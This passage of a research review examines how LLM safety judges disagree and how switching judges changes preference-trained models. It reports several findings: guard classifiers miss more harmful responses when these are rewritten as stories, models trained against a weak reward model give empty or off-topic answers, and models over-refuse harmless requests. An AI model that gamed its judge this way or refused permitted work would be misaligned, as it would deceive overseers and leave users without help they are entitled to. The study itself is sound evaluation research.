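Nearly all of the effect of prompt wording comes from copyright. Sonnet's rate of harmful verdicts on copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points across prompts, probably because it is debatable whether, for example, paraphrasing a protected text does any harm. The rate varied by 5.4 points for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, by 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons, and by 3.5 for cybercrime. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points, and the six-model average varied by only about 12.

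Zhang's result also differs from that of Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who found that changing the model flipped more verdicts on exam answers than changing the level of detail in the prompt. Whether the model or the prompt matters more evidently depends on the task and on how much of the prompt changes. A developer who replaces the judge and rewrites its prompt at once can't tell which change affected the labels.

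### Why the figures range so widely

| Study | Judges | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues, violence | Six | Safe or unsafe | 92%, alpha 0.60 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues, regulated advice | The same six | Safe or unsafe | 74%, alpha −0.04 |
| Pan and colleagues | Five large models | Harmful or not | 87.5%, Fleiss' kappa 0.72 |
| Li and colleagues | Two | Unsafe or not, on 20 principles | Kappa 0.72 to 0.75 |
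| Han and Takahashi | Three, from 4 to 27 billion parameters | Mostly refusal or compliance | 36% to 54% |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | One, with three prompts | Six kinds of response | Kappa 0.747 |
| Zhang, one judge | One, with 12 prompts | Harmful or not | Kappa 0.62 |
| Zhang, several judges | Three, sharing the 12 prompts | Harmful or not | Kappa 0.47 |

Part of the range comes from how common unsafe responses are in each dataset. As in the worked example, the judges in the violence set agreed more often than those in *Omni-SafetyBench* (92% against 87.5%) but had a lower alpha or kappa (0.60 against 0.72). These figures imply that the judges called roughly 11% of the violence responses unsafe and about a third of the *Omni-SafetyBench* responses harmful. At the extreme, Zhang found no variation on harassment, but only because Sonnet never called any of those responses harmful.

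The number of labels also affects how often judges agree. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also asked their judges to sort the requests into benign, malicious or "dual-use" (unclear intent). Gemma labelled about 13% of the advice requests benign and most of the rest dual-use, while Llama labelled more than 80% benign. With only two labels, Gemma would have had to choose between benign and malicious for those dual-use requests, and might have agreed with Llama on many of them.

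Small judges probably agree less often than large ones, though no experiment here isolates the effect of size. Han and Takahashi's lowest agreement figure is for the pair with the largest gap in size, but those two models also come from different developers, and the invalid votes lower every figure. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are both far larger than any judge on Han and Takahashi's committee, but they still disagreed about whether a response was harmful 13% of the time.

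The subject of a request affects agreement most when the judges have no shared idea of what counts as harm. Few models would call instructions for an assault safe, but whether a chatbot may estimate a credit score is a question of policy, and the judges' developers may have answered it differently. Even within a single category, most disagreements are about borderline responses. Pan and colleagues examined 39 cases in which the majority of their judges disagreed with human annotators about harmfulness. The disagreement was about how severe the harm had to be in 24 cases and about cultural context in 10, and the other five were clear mistakes by the judges.

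### What the figures imply for training labels

For training data resembling these test sets, the flip rate can be calculated from raw agreement. It would be about 8% for responses about violence, 12% to 16% for the mixture of harms in *Omni-SafetyBench*, and 26% for regulated advice. If one of the two judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate for regulated advice would rise to about 55%. With Han and Takahashi's committee, the flip rate would be 46% to 64%, but a developer would probably notice so many invalid votes before training on them.

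Where a study reports only kappa, rearranging the formula gives an estimate:

flip rate = (1 − kappa) × (1 − chance agreement)

In Zhang's data, this comes to roughly 8% for rewording the prompt and 10% for changing the model in most comparisons. The two figures are close because harmful verdicts were rare, so even a large difference in kappa involves few labels.

For safety training, the share of *unsafe* labels that would change under a new judge is a more useful measure than raw agreement. On the violence set, a new judge would change only 8% of all labels, but it would switch about a third of the unsafe labels to safe. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, it would switch about a fifth. Raw agreement is higher on the violence set, so a developer who looked only at that measure would think its unsafe labels were less likely to change.

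The judges in these experiments did not choose between two responses to the same prompt, which is how many developers build preference pairs. The effect of changing judges on those pairs depends on how the developer forms them. Suppose the old judge called one response safe and the other unsafe, and the new judge flips each label 10% of the time, independently. The new judge would keep the preference in 81% of pairs, produce a tie in 18% and reverse the preference in 1%. Most of the affected pairs would therefore become ties and drop out of the dataset, while others that the old judge had tied would enter it. If the new judge were only stricter, changing some labels from safe to unsafe but none from unsafe to safe, it would create ties but no reversals.

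Scoring on a finer scale makes ties less likely, but it also makes small differences in scores matter more. Li and colleagues' two judges gave final answers different scores on a five-point scale about 14% of the time, even though many of the items were easy. Such differences could change which pairs pass a cutoff as narrow as LLM-jp's single point.

The two responses a judge compares often come from the same model, so they may be almost equally safe. If judges have to pick one, a slight difference between judges could reverse the preference. Flip rates could therefore be higher for such pairs than for single responses.

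The flips would also be unevenly spread over the data. A developer whose safety prompts are mostly about violence could change judges and keep most of the labels, but one whose prompts are mostly about loans, hiring or copyright might get substantially different labels, possibly with all the changes in the same direction. For example, replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 would change the label from "safe" to "unsafe" on most of the regulated advice and almost never do the reverse.

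## Can a written policy make judges interchangeable?

Judges disagree about safety partly because developers don't define it for them. A sufficiently detailed safety policy might let a developer change the judge and still get nearly the same labels. This has some support outside safety, where the three judges in *QUBRIC* applied the same written criteria and produced about equally good models. But judges often fail to follow a safety policy that departs from what they learned in training. Even when fixed rules determine the verdict, replacing the model that interprets the text can reverse about a tenth of the preference labels.

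### From broad principles to detailed rules

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) objected that general guidelines like those in Constitutional AI, such as "choose the response that is less harmful", leave the judge to decide what is harmful. Their method, developed at OpenAI, splits a policy into statements that a judge can mark true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user's request".

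Rules then rank the possible combinations. A request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi should get a brief refusal, so a short apology with a plain refusal ranks highest, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and hacking instructions rank lowest. During reinforcement learning, software reads the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" for each statement and adds a weighted sum to the ordinary reward:

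total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is the probability that a statement, or a combination of statements such as "ideal refusal", is true of the response. The researchers fitted the weights (w) so that the total reward ranked example responses in the order the rules required. They labeled only 518 responses by hand to tune the judge's prompts.

In human evaluations, 2.7% of the rule-trained model's responses were unsafe, compared with none from a model trained on human safety labels. But the rule-trained model refused only 3.0% of harmless requests, compared with 15.3% for the other model.

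Even with written rules, Mu and colleagues call the choice of judge "highly impactful". They tested four sizes of model as the judge, and average accuracy on the hand-labeled statements rose from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. With larger judges, the trained model refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe. The largest model also judged the evaluation, which may have biased the results toward the model trained on its feedback. The experiment shows that a judge has to be competent to apply written rules, but it does not show whether two competent judges would apply them alike.

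OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the policy to the trained model. A model first answers sensitive requests with the relevant policy text in its prompt, reasoning about that text before each answer. A reward model with access to the policy filters these examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to imitate the reasoning and answers. The same reward model scores new responses during reinforcement learning, so one judge influences both the imitation and reinforcement learning stages.

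OpenAI built on this method for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward for correctly refusing or complying with the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for compliance with the policy and one for helpfulness. They also rewrote the policy on illicit behavior so that the test is now whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action".

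That is a finer standard than a ban on certain requests, and it leaves more to the judge. Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and a cautious one scores 0.6. If the judge gives both a safety score of 1, the detailed answer earns the higher reward. If another judge applying the same policy rates the detailed answer a borderline violation, with a safety score of 0.5, its reward falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. That is below the cautious answer's 0.6, so training favors the cautious answer.

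### Policies that conflict with a judge's training

A judge can seem to follow a policy when it is only applying similar standards from its own training. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) separates the two by changing the policy and measuring the share of verdicts that change, which it calls the judge's steerability. It also measures sensitivity, the share of verdicts that change when the policy stays the same but the judge receives extra information, such as the meaning of new slang in the request.

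The 13 judges tested were ten general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B, and three guard classifiers. The standard policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It classified neutral information on most of these subjects as safe. One variant classified all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. A stricter variant classified any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, so even a request for self-harm support resources should be judged unsafe.

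On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed under the two policy variants, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Their balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, fell from 67% under the standard policy to 58% and 54% under the variants. The drop was smaller, from 73% to 69% and 68%, when the judges assessed a model's response to each request, which is closer to what a training judge does.

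Removing the standard policy left accuracy against human labels almost unchanged. The policy therefore probably did little to make the judges agree with each other, though accuracy doesn't measure agreement directly.

Alloula and colleagues propose that safety training gives a judge firm expectations about what is unsafe, which outweigh the stated policy. To help rule out a general failure to follow instructions, they tested judges on an absurd policy that defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Most judges applied it with more than 95% accuracy, but Llama Guard and Nvidia's Nemotron guard classifier, both trained specifically to recognize unsafe content, did much worse. When the researchers applied the same policy to ordinary safety data, most judges labeled even harmful requests safe, as the policy required, but the Claude models, Nemotron and Cohere's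 small Tiny Aya model got more than 15% wrong.

The researchers also tried hiding the task's focus on safety by replacing the labels SAFE and UNSAFE with 1 and 2 and removing the word "safety" from the instructions. Judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts under the two policy variants. Accuracy improved in eight of ten comparisons across three datasets, in one case from 58% to 68%. But it fell from 68% to 49% when judges assessed responses in the multilingual set under the strict variant, so many of the extra changes there were wrong. The numbered prompt also spelled out both outcomes for each subject, so the neutral labels may not explain the whole effect.

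Some judges were more steerable than others, and those that adapted well to one variant tended to adapt well to the other. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. If a developer with an unusual policy replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the labels would probably move closer to Claude's own standards, even with the same policy in the prompt. Accuracy on a standard test did not reliably predict steerability, so the developer could not rely on it to anticipate this shift.

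Judges also differed in how they responded to definitions added to the policy. Explanations of slang and events from after July 2024 raised the judges' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, by 0.06. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.09 for gpt-oss to a slight loss for Qwen3.

### Changes that should not matter

Judges may respond too little to changes in a policy's meaning, and they can also change their verdicts too much when only its wording changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges that assess the actions of AI agents. Cosmetic rewrites of the policy affected their verdicts about as strongly as changes to its content. The main judges were small, cheap models, but the result held for a larger one too.

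This seems to conflict with Alloula and colleagues' finding that most judges' accuracy stayed about the same across three rewordings of their prompt. But the rewordings kept the category definitions, and accuracy can stay the same while some verdicts become correct and others become wrong.

A judge can also react to the style of a response, which a safety policy may not mention. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labeled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The researchers then compared the miss rates of four guard classifiers, meaning the share of harmful responses that each classified as safe.

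| Guard classifier | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The largest increase, 0.24, means the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses when they read like stories. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer, but it labeled more of the safe stories harmful. With only 50 harmful responses, a difference of 0.02 is one response, and these classifiers are smaller and older than many current judges. Still, two judges that agree on plain answers may disagree once a model starts writing in another style, and a written definition of harm would not prevent that.

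### Moving the verdict into fixed rules

A more radical remedy is to stop asking the model for a verdict. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) proposes a method called *Symbolic Preference Labeling*, in which a language model only fills in a form about the request and the response. Eight fixed rules then turn the form into a verdict.

Llama 3.3 70B reads each request once and records its topic and five yes-or-no attributes. Three concern framing: whether the request presents itself as study, history or fiction. The other two record whether it asks for a specific method or for step-by-step instructions. Four more attributes describe each response, including whether it mainly refuses and whether it gives substantive information. The rules amount to the following:

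| Request | Response that refuses | Response that informs without refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless topic | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, framed as study, history or fiction, no method or steps | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance |
| Sensitive topic, neither framing nor method or steps | No verdict, except that a self-harm refusal with crisis resources is justified | No verdict |

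A response that neither refuses nor informs counts as partial compliance, whatever the request. The five verdicts, from best to worst, are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. In each pair, the response with the better verdict is labeled as chosen. If the verdicts tie or no rule applies to one of the responses, the pair gets no label.

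For the wifi request, the model should record the topic as illegal activity and note that the user wants a method, which puts the request in the second row and makes the one-line refusal justified. If the model classifies the longer response, which adds security advice, as mainly a refusal, that response is justified too and the pair is dropped. If the model classifies it as mainly informative, the verdict is harmful compliance, and training will favor the one-line refusal.

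When a request is read this way, the longer response can never win under the rules, however safe its advice is. The form records whether a response contains useful information, but not whether that information would help with a break-in. A developer who objects to the label can therefore see that the fix is to change the rules, not to use a better model. An ordinary judge's verdict would not reveal this, even with an explanation, because the explanation might not match what produced the verdict.

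The system stores the completed forms, the rule that applied and the resulting verdicts. Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 labels in their training set from these records without calling the model again. They also used a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, to show that no two rules can give the same response different verdicts. Of the 5,120 possible ways to fill in the form, 476 match no rule.

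### What still depends on the model

The rules apply identically every time, but their result depends on what the model wrote on the form. Lyu and Rahmani compared its entries for 200 requests with the most common answers from six people. The entries matched those answers 94% of the time for specific methods, 78% for study framing and 76% for step-by-step instructions. The model never missed a request for steps, but it marked 43 requests as asking for steps when the people did not. The people also disagreed considerably about study framing, so some of the model's errors there reflect the vagueness of the attribute. Lyu and Rahmani did not check the entries about responses against human labels.

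The model did not complete the form for eight of the 200 requests. All eight were among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, and the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead. Its safety training apparently interfered with a task that only required it to describe the request. Mu and colleagues had avoided this kind of problem by using a judge trained only to be helpful, which they found more precise at labeling disallowed content.

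Lyu and Rahmani also replaced the model while keeping the rules fixed, which tests whether written rules make models interchangeable. When GLM-4.5-Air filled in the request attributes, 46 of the 465 labels reversed and another 10 disappeared because no rule applied. With Mistral Large, 40 reversed and 29 disappeared. When the new model also described the responses, the total share of labels that changed rose to 18% for GLM and 23% for Mistral.

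Those totals are no lower than the flip rate of 12% to 16% among the large judges in *Omni-SafetyBench*, although labels on pairs and labels on single responses are not strictly comparable. The test also included only pairs that Llama's entries had labeled, so it could not count new labels that another model would have added. GLM and Mistral ran at lower numerical precision than Llama, which may account for some of the difference.

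The rules keep many disagreements between the models from changing a label. On a larger set of 2,572 requests, the three models gave identical values for all six request attributes only 26% of the time. Llama identified study framing in 1,382 requests, GLM in 771 and Mistral in 276. Yet removing study framing from the 292 labeled pairs where it was present erased 61 labels and reversed none. By contrast, 93 of 246 labels reversed when a request that Llama had recorded as not asking for a specific method was marked as asking for one. A developer who uses such a system should check that attribute especially carefully before changing models.

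How the model fills in the form can matter as much as which model does it. In an earlier version, Llama reread the request with each response, and in 291 of 481 pairs it described the same request differently the second time. Having Llama read each request once, without a response, reversed 65 of the 465 labels, more than switching to either replacement model did. This changed how often a trained model refused harmless requests.

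## Do models trained on different judges' preference labels behave differently?

Models trained on different competent judges' labels usually score within a point or two of each other on general benchmarks. They can still differ in ways those benchmarks barely measure, such as how long their answers are or how often they refuse harmless requests. How much the models differ depends on how many labels differ, which ones, and the rule that turns a judge's scores into preference pairs.

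### From scores to pairs

Suppose a model writes four responses to the wifi prompt. One judge scores responses A, B, C and D as 8, 7, 4 and 2, and another scores them 6, 8, 5 and 1. The judges disagree about every score, but the effect on the training data depends on how the developer pairs the responses.

| Pairing rule | First judge's data | Second judge's data |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score over lowest | A over D | B over D |
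| Highest score over a random lower one | A over B, C or D | B over A, C or D |
| Every pair in which the chosen response scores at least 7 and leads by at least 2 | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D | B over A, B over C, B over D |

LLM-jp used the first rule. With these scores, D is the rejected response in both datasets and only the chosen response differs, so both models learn to avoid D but learn to favor different good responses. Tülu 3 used the second rule, under which A could be the chosen response in one dataset and the rejected response in the other. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the third rule. In this example, it keeps two pairs with either judge's scores, but A is never the chosen response in the second judge's data.

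A new judge can also create or remove ties, and four equal scores would produce no pairs at all.

### Scattered flips and one-sided flips

The DPO formula shows why two judges with the same flip rate can have very different effects. For each pair, DPO calculates a margin:

m = β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, p₀ is the probability from the frozen starting model, and β is a constant. Training raises the margin m by minimizing −log σ(m), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reversing a label swaps the two responses and turns m into −m, so at the start of training a reversed pair pushes the model equally hard in the opposite direction.

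Randomly reversing a share ε of the labels in a large group of similar pairs shrinks the initial push to 1 − 2ε of its original strength. With 10% of labels reversed, 80% of the push remains, and with 50% reversed, none does. Without reversed labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but with 10% reversed it is lowest at a margin of log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, so the model learns the same preference more weakly.

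Flips concentrated in one subject affect a model differently from the same number of flips spread across all subjects. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 100 of them about loans, and a new judge reverses 100 labels, a flip rate of 10%. If the reversals are spread evenly, the training signal on every subject falls to 80% of its original strength. If they are all about loans, the model learns the opposite preferences on loans, while the signal from the other 900 pairs is unchanged.

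This calculation assumes that the model treats all pairs on a subject alike. A real model may memorize individual pairs or apply what it learns about loans to other subjects. But the distinction helps predict which judge biases matter. A judge that favors whichever response comes first makes scattered errors if the developer shuffles the order, while one that favors long responses pushes the model toward longer responses on every prompt.

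### Five judges, one set of responses

In the Tülu 3 project, Lambert and colleagues ran the most direct test of changing only the judge. They took 10,000 prompts with their responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general requests. Five judges labeled the same responses, and each set of labels was used to train a model with DPO. The table gives the average over twelve benchmarks and four of the individual scores.

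| Judge | Average | Knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 64.8 | 60.4 | 20.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 21.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.9 | 20.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 64.4 | 60.1 | 21.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 18.6 | 62.2 |

The five models' average scores differ by at most 0.7 points, and their safety scores by at most 1.2. Using a judge from another developer made little difference, since the model trained on Llama 3.1 405B's labels scored 0.1 points lower than the one trained on GPT-4o's. The widest gap, 2.9 points, is on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares each model's answers with a reference model's. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

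This is the strongest evidence that the choice among competent judges has a small effect, but it is weaker evidence about safety. UltraFeedback consists mostly of ordinary requests, and the four qualities that Tülu 3's judges rate do not include harmlessness, so the judges had few chances to disagree about what is safe. The safety score is also an average of six tests. If one judge's labels made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, the two changes could cancel out.

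The overall average is not very sensitive to preference training. For the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, the entire DPO stage raised the average from 77.5 to 79.6 and lowered the safety score from 87.7 to 85.5. Changing some of the labels used in that stage is therefore unlikely to move the average much further. Scores for knowledge and mathematics depend mainly on what the model learned earlier.

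### When a fifth of the safety labels change

Lyu and Rahmani's experiment comes closest to testing the effect on safety behavior. They compared two ways of labeling the same 443 preference pairs. In one, Llama 3.3 70B filled in their form and fixed rules produced the label. In the other, the same model was given short descriptions of those rules and labeled the pairs directly. The labels differed on 93 pairs (21%).

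They then trained Gemma 4 12B, an open Google model, five times on each set of labels, using a different random seed each time. The test prompts came from OR-Bench and included 1,319 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 655 toxic requests.

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Refused toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Trained on direct verdicts | 45.58% | 84.76% |
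| Trained on labels from the form and rules | 40.47% | 85.01% |

Over-refusal differed by 5.11 percentage points, or about 67 of the 1,319 requests. The gap was similar for every seed, with a 95% interval of 4.69 to 5.53 points. On toxic requests, the difference was 0.24 points, too small to distinguish from zero, so a benchmark limited to those requests would not have shown the difference in over-refusal.

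The same judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, supplied the judgments for both sets of labels, so the gap shows the effect of changing the labeling method, not the judge. It also shows that reversing a fifth of the labels can noticeably change a model's behavior, even when the prompts, responses and rest of the training stay the same.

A third set of labels came from the earlier version of the method, in which Llama reread the request with each response. Training on these labels too allows three comparisons on the same 443 pairs:

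| Labels compared | Labels that differ | Difference in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version and direct verdicts | 38 | 0.97 points |
| Earlier version and current version | 61 | 4.14 points |
| Direct verdicts and current version | 93 | 5.11 points |

The effect was not proportional to the number of differing labels. The second comparison had 1.6 times as many differing labels as the first and more than four times the effect. When Lyu and Rahmani trained on all 465 pairs instead, the earlier and current versions differed on 65 labels, but over-refusal differed by only 2.99 points.

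The direction of the effect is also hard to predict from the labels. A justified refusal was labeled the better response in 84 of the 443 pairs under the form and rules, but in only 11 under the direct verdicts. Yet the model trained on the form-and-rules labels refused less than the model trained on the direct verdicts. Perhaps those 84 pairs taught the model to distinguish requests for harmful methods from requests that merely mention a sensitive subject, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

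The results come from one trained model and from pairs that the researchers selected partly with the rule-based method. They measured refusals with software that looks for phrases such as "I can't help" in the first 400 characters of a response, so a refusal worded differently would count as compliance.

Lyu and Rahmani did not train on the labels they obtained with GLM-4.5-Air and Mistral Large. Those models reversed 46 and 40 labels respectively, both between the 38 and 61 in the table, so training on their labels might change over-refusal by one to four points. This is a guess, because the effect also depends on which labels are reversed.

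### Three rounds with another judge

In a single round of DPO, the judge affects only the labels. Over several rounds, it also affects the responses it later compares, because each round starts from the model that the previous round produced.

Tsai and colleagues trained two small models this way. In each round, the model wrote five responses to a prompt, the researchers added one written outside the training run, and a judge scored all six. The main runs used GPT-4o as the judge. The others used a larger open model from the trained model's family: Llama 3.1 70B for Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral Large for Mistral 7B. The table shows how often each model's responses beat GPT-4o's, adjusted for length.

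| Stage | Llama 8B, GPT-4o as judge | Llama 8B, Llama 70B as judge | Mistral 7B, GPT-4o as judge | Mistral 7B, Mistral Large as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 31.7% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 37.4% | 9.9% | 16.4% |
| Round 2 | 41.6% | 40.0% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Round 3 | 45.3% | 40.1% | 18.4% | 16.3% |

All four runs improved on the starting model. For Llama, most of the final gap between judges appeared in the third round, and the gap depends heavily on the length adjustment. Without that adjustment, the final win rates were only 0.8 points apart, at 48.3% and 47.5%. For Mistral, the better judge depends on when training stops, since Mistral Large led after one round and GPT-4o after three.

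The clearest difference in behavior was answer length. After one round, Mistral 7B's answers averaged 2,424 characters with GPT-4o as the judge and 8,264 with Mistral Large. By the third round both averages were above 7,000, so the choice of judge mainly affected how quickly the answers reached that length.

The choice of judge may not explain all of these differences. Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once. In another Llama run with GPT-4o as the judge and a slightly different configuration, the final win rate was 43.9% and answers averaged 5,324 characters, compared with 45.3% and 3,786 in the main run. A gap of one or two points between judges is therefore similar to the gap between these two runs with the same judge. The researchers also did not record which model wrote the added response in the runs with open judges, so the responses may have differed along with the labels.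 GPT-4o judged all the evaluations, which could have favored the models trained on its labels.

### When a judge breaks the model

The effect is much larger when the judge is easy to fool. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used online DPO, in which the model writes new responses throughout training and the judge labels them as they arrive. They mainly studied how to choose pairs for labeling, but they also ran the same training with several judges, including an older reward model built on the small language model DeBERTa and the much stronger Skywork-Reward-V2.

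The researchers measured each model's accuracy on seven general benchmarks before and after training. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, over three runs in which they chose pairs at random.

| Trained model | Harmlessness prompts, DeBERTa | Harmlessness prompts, Skywork | General prompts, DeBERTa | General prompts, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −11.5 | +0.2 | +1.1 | −10.4 |
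| Qwen3 1.7B | −5.3 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −9.4 |
| Gemma 2B | −12.4 | +0.3 | +1.2 | −9.6 |

On harmlessness prompts, training on the weaker judge's labels damaged all three models, while training on the stronger judge's labels damaged none. The pattern reversed on general prompts, so a judge's overall quality did not predict whether its labels were safe to train on.

In five of the six cases with large losses, the standard deviation across runs was greater than the average loss. This is consistent with one run in three losing roughly 30 points while the other two lost little. A developer who tried each judge only once could easily have picked the wrong judge.

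Some of the damaged models were unusable. After training with DeBERTa, Llama answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about a rigged election. As Gemma was trained with Beaver, a safety-focused reward model, its answers got shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty. Beaver still scored the trained model's responses higher than the starting model's more than 70% of the time. An empty response is harmless, so a judge that rewards harmlessness without requiring an answer can train a model to give empty responses.

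Newer general-purpose judges caused no such collapse. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness prompts, the same three models' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points. With GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano as the judge on general prompts, the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, changed by −0.1 to +0.3 points. However, Oh and colleagues describe a separate configuration for GPT-5 judges with one fifth the learning rate, and the lower rate may also have prevented collapse. They report win rates for every run, but these cannot be used to rank the judges because each judge scored the model trained on its own labels.

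How the researchers chose pairs also affected the results. When they selected pairs using the model's own uncertainty and preferences instead of at random, the loss for Llama with DeBERTa on harmlessness prompts shrank from 11.5 points to 0.9. On general prompts, the same change turned a 1.1-point gain into a 9.4-point loss.

### The same judge with other instructions

Changing how a judge works can have as large an effect as switching to a new judge. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model before its preference training and tested one decision at a time.

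Researchers first compared two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and a Skywork reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. The Skywork model led a benchmark for judges with 94.3 points to Llama's 84.0, but training on Llama's labels produced the better model, by an average of 1.4 points. The researchers then kept Llama as the judge and tried six different prompts. The trained model's average score ranged from 40.3 to 43.5, compared with 34.0 before training. The simplest prompt, which asked for a score from 0 to 9 for a single response, worked best. The worst results came from the most elaborate prompt, which had the judge compare two responses, answer a checklist of questions and explain itself.

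Small changes in scoring also affected the trained model. Training on a single score taken at temperature 0 produced a model 1.9 points better than training on the average of five scores taken at temperature 1. Averaging usually reduces noise, so more stable scores do not necessarily make better training data.

He and colleagues found the largest effects when they changed which pairs they kept. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more produced a model 9.35 points better than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 produced a model 1.29 points better than pairs whose scores differed by 1, and 5.42 points better than pairs whose scores differed by 4 or more.

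These cutoffs give a new judge another way to affect training. Suppose two judges score responses out of ten and rank them identically, but one scores every response two points lower. If the developer simply pairs the highest-scored response to each prompt with the lowest, both judges produce the same dataset. If the developer keeps only pairs whose chosen response scores at least 8, the harsher judge's dataset loses every pair whose chosen response got an 8 or 9 from the other judge. A developer who changes judges therefore has to reset the cutoffs, or differences between the resulting models may partly reflect which prompts and responses were kept.

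The researchers repeated their main experiments with different prompts and with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, and report that the same design choices worked best. None of their benchmarks measured safety, so a simple prompt may not be the best choice for safety labels. A prompt to rate "overall quality" doesn't specify how much weight the judge should give to harm.

### Why label differences often matter so little

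In Google's early experiments, a large drop in label quality had little effect on the trained model. Lee and colleagues trained summarizers on preference labels from two sizes of PaLM 2, using a reward model rather than DPO. The extra-small version matched people's preferences between summaries 15 percentage points less often than the large version. But people preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time with the extra-small judge and 71% with the large one.

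Averaging the verdicts over both orders probably limited the damage from the small judge's position bias. If a judge picks the same position each time, its averaged verdict is close to a tie, which weakens the training signal but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. Agreement with people was an unreliable guide in the comparison of prompts as well, where the labels that produced the more accurate reward model produced the worse summarizer.

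In 2024, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* offered another reason two judges might produce similar models: preference training sometimes adds little. The researchers first trained models to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained them on preference labels from GPT-4 or Claude. For most models, the second step raised the win rate by more than ten points. But it added little or nothing when the models had first imitated the judge's own answers. The earlier gains had come almost entirely from using a judge stronger than the model that wrote the training answers. When preference training adds nothing with either judge, a comparison will find no difference between them, however much their labels disagree.

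Results also depend on the model being trained. In a test with a single judge, the researchers swapped the preference data of two models, so that each learned from pairs containing the other's responses. Mistral 7B scored 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama 7B's. Llama scored 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. Replacing thousands of responses changed each model's score by 2.6 points, and Mistral still scored over 20 points higher than Llama.

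These findings help explain why the choice of judge made less difference in Tülu 3 than in other studies. Capable judges agree when one response is clearly better, and those comparisons teach a model most of what it can learn about general skills. They disagree more often on close calls, where choosing either response does little harm and scattered reversals partly cancel out. The choice of judge matters more when a judge has a consistent weakness that new responses can exploit, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments, or when a behavior depends directly on the close calls, such as refusing a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

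Which labels change should therefore matter more for safety training than the overall flip rate. Suppose a developer replaced GPT-4o mini with Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most regulated advice unsafe, and asked it to pick the safer response in each pair. Haiku would presumably pick the more cautious one, and many labels could flip in the same direction. A model trained on those labels would probably refuse more questions about loans, but this would barely change its average score over twelve general benchmarks.

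## What changes when the judge scores the model during reinforcement learning?

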